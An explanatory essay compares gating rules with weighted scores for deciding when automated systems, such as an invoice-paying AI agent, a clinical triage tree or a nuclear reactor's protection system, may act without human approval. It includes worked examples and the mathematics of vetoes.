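# Gating Rules and Weighted Averages in Deciding When Automated Systems May Act Autonomously

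## Gates, weighted scores and the decision to let a machine act

A machine that acts without waiting for a person's approval needs a rule that turns several considerations into a yes or no. The rule may run in a reactor's protection system, an aircraft's flight computer, or a software agent, a program built around an AI model that carries out tasks such as paying invoices. The considerations vary by field, but designers mostly combine them in one of two ways. A gating rule stops the action if any one condition fails, regardless of the others. A weighted average adds up the weighted factors, so strength on one can make up for weakness on another. Both rules permit the action when every factor is good and stop it when every factor is bad, but they can give different results when some factors are good and others are bad.

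Here, a system acts autonomously when it executes an action without a person approving that instance. Writing the rule beforehand or reading the log afterward does not count as approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy more broadly, as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and grades it by the user's role, from operator to observer. Its main argument, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, also applies to the narrower meaning. A program that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has more autonomy than a very capable agent that must consult its user before each step.

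### One payment under two rules

A gate is a condition that must be met for an action to proceed, whatever the other factors. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) describes the usual form in software agents, a deterministic checkpoint between the agent's decision and its execution. If the condition concerns a measured quantity, the gate also needs a setpoint, the value at which it switches between allowing and blocking the action.

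A weighted scoring rule multiplies each factor's value by a weight, adds the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Such rules are compensatory, meaning that good performance on some criteria may make up for poorer performance on others, as the Government Analysis Function cautions in its guide for British civil servants, *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024). Gates are non-compensatory. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) defines this for AI agents as meaning that no high score elsewhere can offset a failed mandatory condition.

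Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. For each one, it has three numbers between 0 and 1: its confidence that the invoice is genuine, its authority to spend the money, and the reversibility of the payment. The company has set the threshold at 0.7, and the agent pays if the score reaches it. An invoice arrives that requires an irreversible bank transfer.

| Factor | Value | Weight | Contribution |
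|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| Authority | 1 | 0.3 | 0.300 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0.2 | 0.000 |
| Weighted score | | | 0.775 |

The weighted score clears the threshold, so the agent pays. If a gate on reversibility replaces the weighted score, any setpoint above zero blocks the payment, regardless of the 0.95.

The weights deserve a second look, because they have consequences that whoever chose them may not have intended. Total irreversibility can cost a payment at most 0.2 points. An agent with full authority will therefore make an unrecoverable transfer whenever its confidence is 0.8 or higher. Authority fares little better: an agent with no authority at all, but with perfect confidence and a fully reversible payment, scores exactly 0.7 and pays. Only confidence carries enough weight to stop a payment by itself, since the other two factors together reach no more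 than 0.5. (A weighted sum preserves every factor's veto only if its threshold exceeds the highest total possible with one factor at zero, here 0.8.)

Weighted scoring still suits the decisions the civil service guide is meant for, such as where to put a training centre, where more floor space can make up for a worse rail connection and the aim is a good overall balance. Besanson separates choosing among acceptable options from checking whether an action is acceptable at all, and objects only to using weighted scoring for the check. Zabolotnii objects more sharply that when the factors are safety conditions, compensation allows an action that violates one condition to go ahead because it satisfies another.

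The choice between a gate and a score depends on whether confidence can compensate for irreversibility. A score describes the finance director's policy better than a gate does if she would send an unrecoverable £20 given enough confidence in the invoice, but misrepresents it if no amount of confidence would change her mind. Gates also block some actions that a score would allow. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares a compensatory score over several software modules with a veto rule, under which any one module can reject a proposal, and treats the veto rule as the lower bound on how many proposals are accepted.

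### Trees and hybrids

A decision tree is a fixed sequence of questions in which each answer leads either to a decision or to the next question. The payment decision fits into three:

```
Does the agent have authority for this payment?
|-- no  --> refuse
|-- yes --> Can the company get the money back?
            |-- no  --> ask a person
            |-- yes --> Is confidence at least 0.8?
                        |-- no  --> hold the invoice for checking
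                        |-- yes --> pay
```

The bank transfer leaves the tree at the second question, so its high confidence is never considered. Every "no" ends in the agent not paying, so the tree is a series of gates. Reordering the questions would not change which invoices the agent pays, but it would change what happens to the rest.

But trees can be compensatory. Replacing "ask a person" with a test of whether confidence is at least 0.99 and the sum is under £50 means that high confidence can make up for irreversibility in small payments. The order of the rules can also matter. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-stage approval procedure for agents, with risk measured by reversibility and potential damage: rules deny dangerous actions, then rules allow low-risk ones, then a person decides the rest. An action that matches both a deny rule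 and an allow rule is blocked because the deny rules come first, but it would go ahead if the first two stages were swapped.

Hybrid rules combine gates with a score, and the most common version applies the gates first. TeachBooks, an online textbook, defines the best choice as the alternative with the highest weighted rating that also meets every "veto-criterion", a condition an option must satisfy to be viable. The civil service guide also allows absolute minimums that remove options before scoring. For the payment agent, this would mean gates on authority and reversibility, followed by a score for matters of degree, such as how well the invoice matches past ones from the same supplier.

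The other version keeps the weighted score and adds a trigger outside it. *Epi-Logic* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents while they run, sums seven weighted measures of how badly a situation fits the agent's assumptions and keeps an eighth separate. A substantiated finding on the eighth puts the agent into at least a warning mode, whatever the total. If the eighth were included in the sum, the effect of that finding would depend on the other seven values. *Epi-Logic* presents the separation as a design decision and doesn't claim to derive it from a formal result. That seems right, because the case for it rests on how serious a finding on the eighth measure is.

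### Permission to continue, trigger to stop

Some systems state their rule as a permission, such as "continue only if conditions A, B and C all hold." Others state it as a trigger, such as "stop if A, B or C fails." These rules are equivalent, because "not all of the conditions hold" means the same as "at least one of them fails." A permission check before a payment and a shutdown trigger on a running machine therefore have the same logical structure.

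Work on AI agents uses both forms. Zabolotnii defines permission to act as a conjunction, in which every applicable gate must return 1. In *The Stochastic Gap* (2026), the agent hands a case to a person if any of three conditions holds: it has too few past examples of the situation, its next step is too uncertain, or too much money is at stake. Equivalently, the agent may act only if it has enough examples, the uncertainty is low enough and the sum is small enough.

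The equivalence assumes that every condition has a definite answer, but sensors fail and records go missing. When an answer is missing, a permission check that requires a "yes" stops the machine, while a trigger that requires a sign of failure lets it carry on. The designer therefore has to decide explicitly how to handle missing answers. Zabolotnii gives each gate a third value, "unknown", which blocks the action just as a failure does. NASA's *Safety-Critical Software Design Requirements* likewise recommends logic that prohibits a command until the software has explicitly confirmed all its prerequisites.

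Blocking an action when in doubt is safe only if not acting is safe, which depends on what the gate controls. If it controls an ordinary operation, such as making a payment, a false alarm causes some delay. Other gates control a protective action. Suppose the payment agent can also freeze all transfers to a supplier whose account looks hijacked, but does so only when three separate signs of fraud are present. One broken data feed then prevents the freeze, and the transfers continue. This gate uses the same logic as before, requiring all three conditions to hold, but here the safe response to doubt is to act.

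NASA's *Software Safety Analysis* sorts functions into those that must work and those that must not work at the wrong time. A function can belong to both groups. For example, a spacecraft must open its solar panels to get power, but opening them during ascent would endanger it. The handbook therefore warns that if any one of several signals can trigger a response, a single false signal may start it when it should stay off, and that if a change of state requires several signals together, a single missing signal may prevent a necessary change.

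### Wrong blocks and wrong passes

A rule makes a wrong block when it stops an action that should have gone ahead, and a wrong pass when it allows an action that should have been stopped. The action is whichever one the gate guards, such as making a payment or freezing transfers. Stopping the payment agent from paying a genuine electricity bill is a wrong block, and the company owes a late fee. Stopping it from freezing transfers to a hijacked account is also a wrong block, and a far more expensive one.

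Wrong blocks and wrong passes need separate counts, because a single accuracy figure would treat a late fee and a stolen transfer as the same kind of error. Moving a setpoint usually reduces one error and increases the other. Raising the confidence the agent needs before it pays lets fewer forged invoices through but sends more genuine ones to the queue. Besanson shows that adding a gate never makes the combined rule more permissive, so long as no gate alters the action under review. A designer who adds a gate after every incident will reduce wrong passes, if the gates detect anything useful, but will accumulate wrong blocks over time.

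Some wrong passes result from missing checks rather than from how the rule combines its factors. If no check compares the bank details on an invoice with those in the supplier's file, a forged invoice with altered details can pass every gate, and it can score well too. Zabolotnii acknowledges this limit of his own proposal, noting that a non-compensatory rule determines what happens to the signals it receives but cannot supply a missing detector.

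### What happens after a stop

After stopping an action, a system needs a fallback, such as shutting down, holding, pulling over or asking a person. Holding an invoice for a day or two does little harm, but machines in motion have fewer options. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that watches the main controller and hands over to a simpler backup when safety requires it. A car can usually brake to a halt, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot, so its backup may have to fly it in safe circles. A spacecraft may need a safe orbit to wait in.

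The fallback also limits where the setpoint can go. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. A gate that checked only for a collision would pass the car because it has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The gate has to trip while the fallback can still work, so it will sometimes interrupt a driver who was about to brake anyway.

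A fallback can itself cause harm. In one of NASA's worked examples, spacecraft software stops the oxygen supply when two of three smoke detectors report fire for five consecutive cycles. Oxygen feeds a fire, but the crew also needs it to breathe. NASA accepts the risk because a lack of oxygen would take about an hour and a half to injure anyone, which leaves time to put on suits and restore the flow by hand, while a fire spreads much faster. The same gate might be a bad idea if the crew had a smaller reserve of air. Outside spaceflight, Zabolotnii lists delayed care, denied service and downtime among the harms that always stopping when in doubt can cause.

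Sometimes the fallback is to change the action so that it passes. The agent might pay by a card that allows refunds instead of making the unrecoverable transfer. The payment now passes the reversibility gate, but the agent may have a lower spending limit on the card, so the earlier result from the authority gate no longer applies. Besanson therefore requires every gate to be run again on the altered action before anything executes.

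Escalation, the fallback that hands the decision to a person, works only if someone is available to decide. Zabolotnii requires that a qualified reviewer be able to answer before the deadline. If nobody can, the system defers or stops, and silence never counts as approval. Too many requests also weaken escalation, because people who constantly see approval prompts start to click "approve" by reflex, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* calls approval fatigue. Wrong passes then go through even though a person has formally approved them.

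An override is an authorised way for a person to set a gate aside in a particular case, typically because the gate has given the wrong result. It differs from escalation, in which the system refers the decision to a person, because the person initiates it. Without an override, a wrong block can stand until somebody rewrites the rule, but if overriding is easy, a tired or hurried operator can allow an action that the gate correctly blocked. NASA requires an operator to take at least two independent actions to override any safety-critical function, for instance confirming on screen and then pressing a physical button, so that a single slip cannot disable the protection.

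## The mathematics of vetoes and weighted sums

An irreversible transfer passed the payment agent's scoring rule because the threshold, 0.7, was too low for the weights. A higher threshold would have stopped the transfer, but also some unobjectionable payments. Besanson proves in a few lines exactly how high the threshold has to be.

### When a weighted sum keeps a veto

The score is S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where each value sᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and no weight is negative. The rule permits an action if S is at least the threshold T. An action fails a factor outright if its value on that factor is 0.

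If an action fails one factor outright, S cannot exceed the sum of the other weights, because every other value is at most 1. This ceiling is highest when the failed factor has the smallest weight. Let L be that highest ceiling, which is the sum of all the weights except the smallest. Besanson shows that some action with an outright failure can pass if and only if T ≤ L.

If T ≤ L, an action that scores 0 on the factor with the smallest weight and 1 on every other factor passes, because its total is exactly L. If T > L, the rule stops any action that fails a factor outright, because such an action scores at most L. If the rule uses the lowest value instead of the sum, any positive threshold stops such an action, because its lowest value is 0.

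The payment agent's weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so L is 0.8 and the threshold must be higher than that. A payment with 0.8 for confidence, 0.8 for authority and 0.7 for reversibility scores 0.40 + 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.78, so the agent refuses it even though none of its scores is poor.

An action loses wᵢ(1 − sᵢ) on each factor. With a threshold above L, an action can pass only if its losses across all factors total less than the smallest weight, which is the loss from failing completely on the least important factor.

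With n equal weights that add up to 1, L is 1 − 1/n. The threshold must therefore exceed 0.67 for three factors, 0.9 for ten and 0.95 for twenty. Unequal weights push the threshold higher still, because the smallest weight is then less than 1/n. If the company wants a missing purchase-order number to stop a payment but gives that factor a weight of 0.02, the threshold must exceed 0.98, and almost no payments pass. A condition that is mandatory but has a small weight is much easier to handle as a gate.

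The result also applies only to values of exactly 0. With the threshold at 0.81, a payment with perfect confidence and authority but a reversibility of 0.05 scores 0.81 and goes through. Blocking every payment with a reversibility below 0.5 would require a threshold of at least 0.9, since a value just under 0.5 adds almost 0.1 to the 0.8 from the other two factors.

### Counting the wrong passes

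Besanson encountered the difference between a zero and a merely bad value in his own checks. He considers three gates, which examine an agent's authority, budget and evidence. Each gate gives one of five responses, which he values at 1 for admitting the action, 0.75 for substituting better evidence, 0.5 for degrading the action, 0.25 for escalating it and 0 for blocking it. This makes 125 possible profiles. The gating rule holds the 98 that contain at least one escalation or block, and lets the other 27 through.

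Only 61 of the 98 profiles contain an outright block, which counts as zero. When Besanson tested an earlier draft of his result against all 98, it gave the wrong prediction in 25 of 800 random trials. In each of the 25, the 0.25 assigned to an escalation had helped push the profile over the threshold. He then restricted the test to the 61 profiles with a zero, and all 1,064 checks agreed with the proof.

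He also counted how many of the 98 a weighted score would admit, using 66 sets of weights and four thresholds, or 264 combinations. The worst combination admitted 48. This is unsurprising, because the combination he gives as an example puts all the weight on the budget gate and ignores the other two. With its threshold of 0.5, it admits all 75 profiles in which the budget gate doesn't escalate or block. Of these, 27 are acceptable, and the other two gates would have stopped the remaining 48.

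Sensible weights do hardly better at that threshold, though. With equal weights on the three gates, a count of the same 125 profiles gives the following:

| Threshold | Held profiles that pass (of 98) | Acceptable profiles that fail (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 17 |

A threshold of 0.7 is above L, which is 2/3 here, so no profile with an outright block passes. The three remaining wrong passes each combine one escalation with two full admissions. Removing them as well means refusing most of the acceptable profiles. The table counts every profile once, but in practice some would be far more common than others, so it doesn't predict error rates. It does show how quickly refusals of acceptable profiles increase when a designer uses the threshold in place of a gate.

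### Whether any choice of weights can guarantee a veto

*The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* (Lavi, 2026) makes a stronger claim than Besanson. Lavi's theorem states that a compensatory score is not equivalent to a rule under which every required condition must hold. He concludes that no choice of weights can guarantee such a rule unless the designer turns the score into an explicit set of hard constraints.

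His example is an online platform that uses AI to detect abuse. The system proposes to disable an account immediately because of repeated automated flags, similarity to known malicious patterns, high model confidence and earlier suspicious activity. Their weighted score clears the threshold, so the platform disables the account. But nobody has verified the context. The user's device may have been compromised, or other users may have coordinated their reports. If verified context is a required condition, the system escalates the case or asks for more information instead.

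The example is a good argument for checking context but a weaker one against weighted sums. Lavi's score has four factors, none of which is context. The account is disabled because that check is missing, and gates on the same four signals could have disabled it too.

Besanson reports a counterexample to Lavi's general claim. Give three factors a weight of 1 each and set the threshold at 2.5. An action that fails one factor outright can score at most 2, so it never passes. In his proof, Lavi sets the other factors high enough to reach the threshold, but this is possible only if their weights add up to at least the threshold, and here they add up to 2. Besanson had made much the same mistake in an earlier draft, where he claimed that any score that rises with every factor, and can admit at least one action, must violate a veto. An automated reviewer found the counterexample, and he replaced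 the claim with the condition T ≤ L.

Lavi could answer that a score with so high a threshold has become a set of hard constraints, which his conclusion allows for. That is true if every factor is a yes or no, because then an action passes only if every answer is yes, but it isn't true of graded factors. In the counterexample, a zero on any factor rules an action out, while values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 add up to 2.5 and pass. The score is still compensatory for smaller failings, because strength on the first two factors makes up for some weakness on the third.

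Both papers are preprints. Besanson commissioned four rounds of automated review for his, but it has had no human peer review. Its proof is short enough for anyone to check by hand. Lavi's practical advice still holds despite the error in his mathematics. A gate on authority remains in place when someone changes the weights, whereas a veto that depends on the threshold is not an explicit rule in the program and can disappear when someone adds a factor or adjusts a weight.

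### A tree written as a sum

Some weighted scores reproduce a decision tree exactly. Woike, Hoffrage and Martignon (2017) illustrate this in *Integrating and Testing Natural Frequencies, Naïve Bayes, and Fast-and-Frugal Trees* with a tree for patients who may be having a heart attack. They credit the general result to *Categorization with limited resources* (Martignon, Katsikopoulos and Woike, 2008).

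The patients come from a trial at a 100-bed rural hospital, which Green and Mehr (1997) describe in *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* Resident doctors decided whether a patient with suspected cardiac ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart, needed the coronary care unit or an ordinary monitored bed. On alternate weeks they had cards with probability charts from an instrument that turns seven clinical and electrocardiogram variables into a single probability (Hagen, 1997). The cards made no measurable difference. Use of the unit had already fallen sharply at least six months before the trial, after a talk that explained the instrument. Green and Mehr suggest that the doctors had learned which signs to look for and no longer needed the calculation.

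The tree uses at most three questions. The first is whether the electrocardiogram shows an elevated ST segment, a part of the trace that can rise during a heart attack. Of the 89 patients in the trial, 33 had this sign, and the tree classifies them as high risk on that basis alone. The second question, for the other 56, is whether chest pain is the main symptom. Chest pain was not the main symptom for 29 of them, and the tree classifies these patients as low risk. The third question, for the remaining 27, is whether they have any other symptom of a heart attack. The tree classifies the 17 who had one as high risk and the other 10 as low risk.

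A score gives the same answers if each yes counts as 1, each no counts as 0, and the three questions have weights of 4, 2 and 1. A patient is at high risk if the score is above 2.

| ST segment elevated | Chest pain the main symptom | Other symptom | Score | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | high |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | high |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | high |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | high |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | high |
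| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | low |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | low |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | low |

This works because each weight exceeds the sum of all later weights (4 > 2 + 1 and 2 > 1). At the first question where two patients' answers differ, the one who answers yes gains that question's weight and can lose at most the sum of the later weights, which is smaller. The score therefore ranks patients by the first question on which they differ, as a dictionary orders words by the first differing letter. A tree in which every question has an answer that ends the questioning splits that ranking at one point. Conversely, any score with such weights, whatever its threshold, matches some tree of this kind.

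Moving the cut gives different rules with the same weights. If only scores above 6 count as high risk, a patient needs all three signs, so each sign has a veto. This agrees with Besanson's condition, since the largest total that leaves one weight out is 4 + 2 = 6. If every score above 0 counts, any single sign is enough. Woike and colleagues call trees of these two types "rakes", because all the early exits lie on one side. The order of questions doesn't affect a rake's classifications. The payment tree that sends every "no" to some form of not paying is a rake. The coronary-care tree is not, because the absence of chest pain determines the classification only for patients whose ST segment is normal.

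The tree and the score give the same classifications, but the tree requires fewer questions. Classifying the 89 patients takes 172 questions with the tree and 267 with the score, which needs all three answers for every patient. The difference matters if a question stands for a slow or painful test.

According to Woike and colleagues, Green and Mehr found the tree more accurate than either the doctors' judgment or logistic regression, a standard method of fitting a weighted score to data. That comparison deserves some caution because the same 89 patients were used to build the tree and measure its accuracy. The tree also makes at least one choice that those data don't support. It classifies patients with an elevated ST segment and neither of the other signs as high risk, but neither of the two such patients had a heart attack. Two patients are weak evidence for making an exception, however.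 When Woike and colleagues tested trees on new cases in 11 medical data sets, the trees generally did better than a method that looked up the record of past patients with exactly the same combination of signs.

### Vetoes against large shortfalls

ELECTRE, a family of decision methods that the French researcher Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s, combines a weighted vote with vetoes. It compares options in pairs. One option "outranks" another if the criteria on which it is at least as good carry enough of the total weight, and if it isn't worse on any criterion by more than that criterion's veto threshold. Some versions compare each option with a fixed reference profile, which suits deciding whether to permit or stop an action.

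Suppose the company's reference profile is 0.8 for confidence, 0.8 for authority and 0.5 for reversibility. A payment must match or exceed the profile on criteria that carry at least 0.7 of the weight, and the veto threshold for reversibility is a shortfall of 0.3. The irreversible transfer exceeds the profile on confidence and authority, which together carry 0.8 of the weight, so it meets the 0.7 requirement. But its shortfall of 0.5 on reversibility triggers the veto. A payment that the company could partly recover, with a reversibility of 0.4, falls short by only 0.1 and goes through.

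Against a fixed profile, the veto is a gate with its setpoint at 0.2, the reference value minus the veto threshold. ELECTRE adds the region between 0.2 and 0.5, where a payment is below standard on reversibility but can still pass on its other merits. This describes many real policies better than a pure gate or a pure score does. For example, a company may accept a payment that would be somewhat hard to recover, but not one that would be impossible to recover. However, someone has to choose and defend one more number.

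### Evidence about one thing

Weighted scores have a strong record in judgment and prediction. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the best-known case for them in a 1979 article on "improper" linear models, whose weights aren't chosen to best fit the data and may all be equal. *Reasoning under Uncertainty* (2013) summarizes the surprising finding that a linear model of an expert's judgments usually performs better than the expert, even with equal weights. Dawes's explanation was that people are good at picking out the relevant factors but poor at combining them. A formula at least combines them the same way every time.

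Simple scores also resist a single odd value. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes "tallying", a rule that counts how many features favor each option, and notes that one very large difference cannot swing the result. This helps if the large difference comes from a faulty meter, but does harm if the meter is right and the other factors are unrelated to what it measures.

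When the factors are all evidence about one hidden fact, the use of a sum follows from probability theory. Woike and colleagues give figures for 10,000 women, 100 of whom have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80 of the 100 women with cancer and for 950 of the 9,900 without it. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 8.3, meaning that a positive result is about 8.3 times as likely if the woman has cancer. An ultrasound is positive for 95 of the 100 and for 396 of the 9,900, which gives a likelihood ratio of 23.75.

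Before any test, the odds of cancer are 1 to 99. If the two tests err independently, each result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

```
odds after both tests = odds before × ratio for test 1 × ratio for test 2
```

Two positive results give 1/99 × 8.3 × 23.75, or odds of about 2 to 1, which is a probability of two thirds. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, to which each result adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The weights follow from how often each result occurs with and without the disease, rather than from personal judgment.

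Compensation is correct here because a negative ultrasound, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.05, more than cancels out a positive mammogram. Of the 916 women with a positive mammogram and a negative ultrasound, four have cancer. Under a rule that sent every woman with a positive mammogram to surgery, whatever the ultrasound showed, surgeons would operate on 912 healthy women in this group to treat the four with cancer.

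The same reasoning applies to whether an invoice is genuine. The sender's address, the wording and the match with past invoices all bear on that one question, and good results on two of them should be able to outweigh a slight oddity in the third. If a finding never occurs with genuine invoices, its likelihood ratio for "genuine" is zero and the logarithm is minus infinity, so no other evidence can outweigh it and the sum produces a veto without a separate rule. The sum can be wrong, however, if two checks use the same database, because one mistaken record will count as two independent pieces of evidence.

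Better evidence that the invoice is genuine doesn't make it more likely that the agent has authority to pay it. These are separate requirements, so adding them together gives a number that measures neither. The natural structure for the payment agent is to score each requirement that rests on several pieces of evidence, then apply a gate to each score. Several weak pieces of evidence for authority can then add up, but they can't make up for a doubtful invoice.

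Reversibility doesn't fit neatly into either description, because it affects how much a mistake would cost but not whether the invoice is genuine. Suppose the company loses C if it pays a forged invoice and pays a late fee F if it holds a genuine one. If the invoice is genuine with probability p, paying has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)C < pF, or p > C/(C + F). With a £50 late fee, p must exceed 0.29 if the company can reverse the payment for £20 in administrative costs, and 0.995 if the payment is an unrecoverable £10,000.

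Reversibility thus changes the confidence required to act, a trade-off that a fixed weight of 0.2 cannot express. As the possible loss grows, the required confidence approaches 1. Beyond some point, that much confidence is not justified for any real system, and a gate that refuses irreversible payments above a certain sum gives nearly the same decisions with far fewer ways to fail. The calculation also assumes that someone can put a price on the loss, which is easy for a payment, but many people would object to pricing an injury.

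### The cost of stacking gates

Adding gates increases the chance that a sound action will be blocked. Suppose each of n gates wrongly blocks a sound action with probability p, independently of the others. The action passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of a wrong block is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten gates that each wrongly block 1% of sound actions together block 9.6% of them, and fifty block 39.5%. To keep the total for ten gates at 1%, each gate can wrongly block only about 0.1% of sound actions.

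Independent errors are close to the worst case. However the gates' errors are related, the chance of a wrong block can't exceed n times p, which is 10% for ten gates with a 1% error rate each. If all ten err on the same actions, the chance falls to 1%. This overlap is not necessarily an improvement, because gates that always agree provide no more protection than one gate.

Measurement noise affects an average less than it affects a set of gates. Suppose ten factors each have a true value of 0.8 and are measured with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 0.1. A gate at 0.6 on a single factor wrongly blocks the action about 2.3% of the time, and ten such gates do so about 21% of the time, because one low reading is enough to block it. The average of the ten readings has a standard deviation of about 0.03 and almost never falls below 0.6. But if one factor's true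 value drops to 0.1 while the other nine stay at 0.8, the average is still 0.73, which is high enough for the action to proceed.

In 30 simulated runs, Besanson's gates never wrongly blocked a clean, authorized and affordable purchase. His gates compare exact records with fixed limits, so p is zero for such purchases, and adding more of these gates would not cause wrong blocks. For gates that depend on sensors or a model's estimates, p is above zero. Adding an eleventh gate to the ten with a 1% error rate would wrongly stop roughly another nine sound actions in every thousand. The extra gate is worth adding only if the bad actions that it alone would catch would do more harm than those nine stops.

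## Nuclear reactors: automatic shutdown and operating limits

A nuclear reactor's protection system automatically shuts the reactor down if any one of about fifteen conditions is outside its limits. Each plant's operating license adds a slower set of gates, which determine how long the reactor may keep running when some of its safety equipment is broken. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces both sets and has created several official ways to relax the slower one.

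### From a sensor to the control rods

The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* describes the protection system in reactors designed by Westinghouse. Electric mechanisms hold up the control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction when they drop into the core. Cutting power to these mechanisms lets the rods fall, which engineers call a trip.

High pressure in the cooling water is one cause of a trip. Four sensors measure the pressure, each with its own wiring and power supply. Each sensor feeds a bistable, an electronic switch that turns its output off when the reading reaches a setpoint of 2,385 pounds per square inch (psi). Two independent logic circuits, called trains, each monitor all four bistables. When at least two bistables are off, each train cuts the current to a coil that holds its own circuit breaker closed. The breaker opens, and the rods fall. The two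 breakers are in series, so opening either one is enough to drop the rods.

Every step from the bistable onward works by removing power, so a dead power supply has the same effect as a dangerous reading. The response to a missing answer is therefore fixed in advance. The same system also starts emergency equipment such as pumps, but it does this by energizing relays, so a loss of power doesn't start them. It is harder to choose a safe state for unpowered equipment when that equipment cools the reactor. At Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 in 2011, for example, cooling valves closed when power was lost.

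A separate chapter of the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* lists the individual trips. Its setpoints are typical values for training, and each plant has its own.

| Measured quantity | Setpoint | Channels that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor power, high setting | above 109% | 2 of 4 |
| Reactor power, low setting | above 25% | 2 of 4 |
| Cooling water pressure, high | above 2,385 psi | 2 of 4 |
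| Cooling water pressure, low | below 1,865 psi | 2 of 4 |
| Water level in the pressurizer, the vessel that controls the pressure | above 92% | 2 of 3 |
| Water level in any one steam generator | below 11.5% | 2 of 3 |

The measurement in any row can trigger a shutdown by itself, but a single channel of that measurement isn't enough. The system counts votes among channels that take the same measurement and applies a gate across different measurements.

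The number of channels required also depends on the action. If any one of the four power channels exceeds 103%, the system prevents the operators and the automatic controls from withdrawing the rods any further. One reading is enough because blocking withdrawal by mistake causes little disruption. A shutdown is far more disruptive, so the system requires two channels above 109% before it shuts the reactor down.

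The federal rule 10 CFR 50.36 (*Technical specifications* in the eCFR) distinguishes a safety limit, which protects the physical barriers around the radioactive material, from the setting at which an automatic device acts to keep the reactor within that limit. The plant must choose the setting so that the automatic action corrects the problem before the reactor exceeds the limit. If the reactor exceeds a safety limit anyway, it must shut down and may not restart until the NRC authorizes it.

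### A weighted formula inside a gate

One trip contains a compensatory formula. This trip protects against a layer of steam forming on the fuel rods, which would insulate them from the water and let them overheat. No sensor measures how close the reactor is to that point. That margin depends on the reactor's power, the temperature and pressure of the water, and how evenly heat production is divided between the top and bottom of the core.

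The system uses the temperature difference between the water leaving and entering the reactor, ΔT, as a measure of power. It compares ΔT with a limit that it recalculates continuously. Without the terms that adjust for timing, the limit is:

```
limit = ΔT₀ × (K₁ − K₂(T − T′) + K₃(P − P′) − f)
```

Here ΔT₀ is the temperature difference at full power, T is the average water temperature and P is the pressure. T′ and P′ are the normal values of T and P at full power, and f is a penalty for uneven heat production. The plant sets the constants K₁, K₂ and K₃.

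Suppose K₂ is 0.02 per degree Fahrenheit and K₃ is 0.001 per psi. Water that is 5 degrees too hot lowers the limit by 10% of ΔT₀. Pressure that is 100 psi above normal raises it by the same amount, so the two cancel out. This makes sense because higher pressure makes it harder for water to boil. All the terms help estimate one hidden quantity, the margin before the steam layer forms, much as several details of an invoice help show whether it is genuine.

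The formula gives the intended protection only while the pressure is between the high and low setpoints in the table. Outside that range, the pressure trips act as gates and shut the reactor down regardless of the formula's result. A similar formula guards against excessive power in the fuel, but its temperature term can only lower the limit, so unusually hot water makes the trip stricter while unusually cool water does not relax it. A designer can therefore choose to allow compensation in only one direction.

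### Switching trips on and off

Some trips are useful only in certain operating states. The 25% power trip stops a runaway startup, but if it stayed active, the reactor could never reach full power. The protection system therefore has permissives, signals that allow operators to block a trip, or that block it automatically, when the reactor is in a state where the trip isn't needed.

Once two of the four power channels exceed 10%, a permissive called P-10 lets the operators block the 25% trip. If three of the four fall below 10%, the system restores the trip automatically. Below about 10% power, another permissive, P-7, automatically blocks the trips for low pressure, high water level and low coolant flow. Above about 39%, low flow in a single cooling loop shuts the reactor down, while between 10% and 39% a shutdown requires low flow in two loops.

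Blocking the 25% trip requires a deliberate act by a person, but the system restores it automatically. An engineering standard, IEEE 279-1971, requires the system to remove any such block when the conditions for it no longer hold. This guards against the common problem of someone setting an override for a good reason and then forgetting it. The trips for high pressure and for power above 109% have no block.

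To test a trip breaker while the reactor is running, technicians close a bypass breaker around it, which temporarily leaves only the other train to protect the reactor. If someone then tries to close the second bypass breaker, both bypass breakers open, so a mistake that would have disabled the whole protection system is more likely to shut the reactor down.

### The arithmetic of two out of four

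Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of a spurious trip during some period and a 1% chance of missing a real problem when one occurs. If a reactor has four independent channels and any two can shut it down, a spurious shutdown requires at least two channels to trip falsely, and a missed shutdown requires at least three to miss the problem.

```
spurious trip = 6 × 0.01² × 0.99² + 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.059%
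missed trip   = 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0004%
```

The factor of 6 is the number of ways to pick two channels from four, and the factor of 4 is the number of ways to pick three. The same method gives the other common arrangements:

| Channels needed to trip | Spurious trip | Missed trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 2 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.030% | 0.030% |
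| 1 of 4 | 3.94% | 0.000001% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.059% | 0.0004% |

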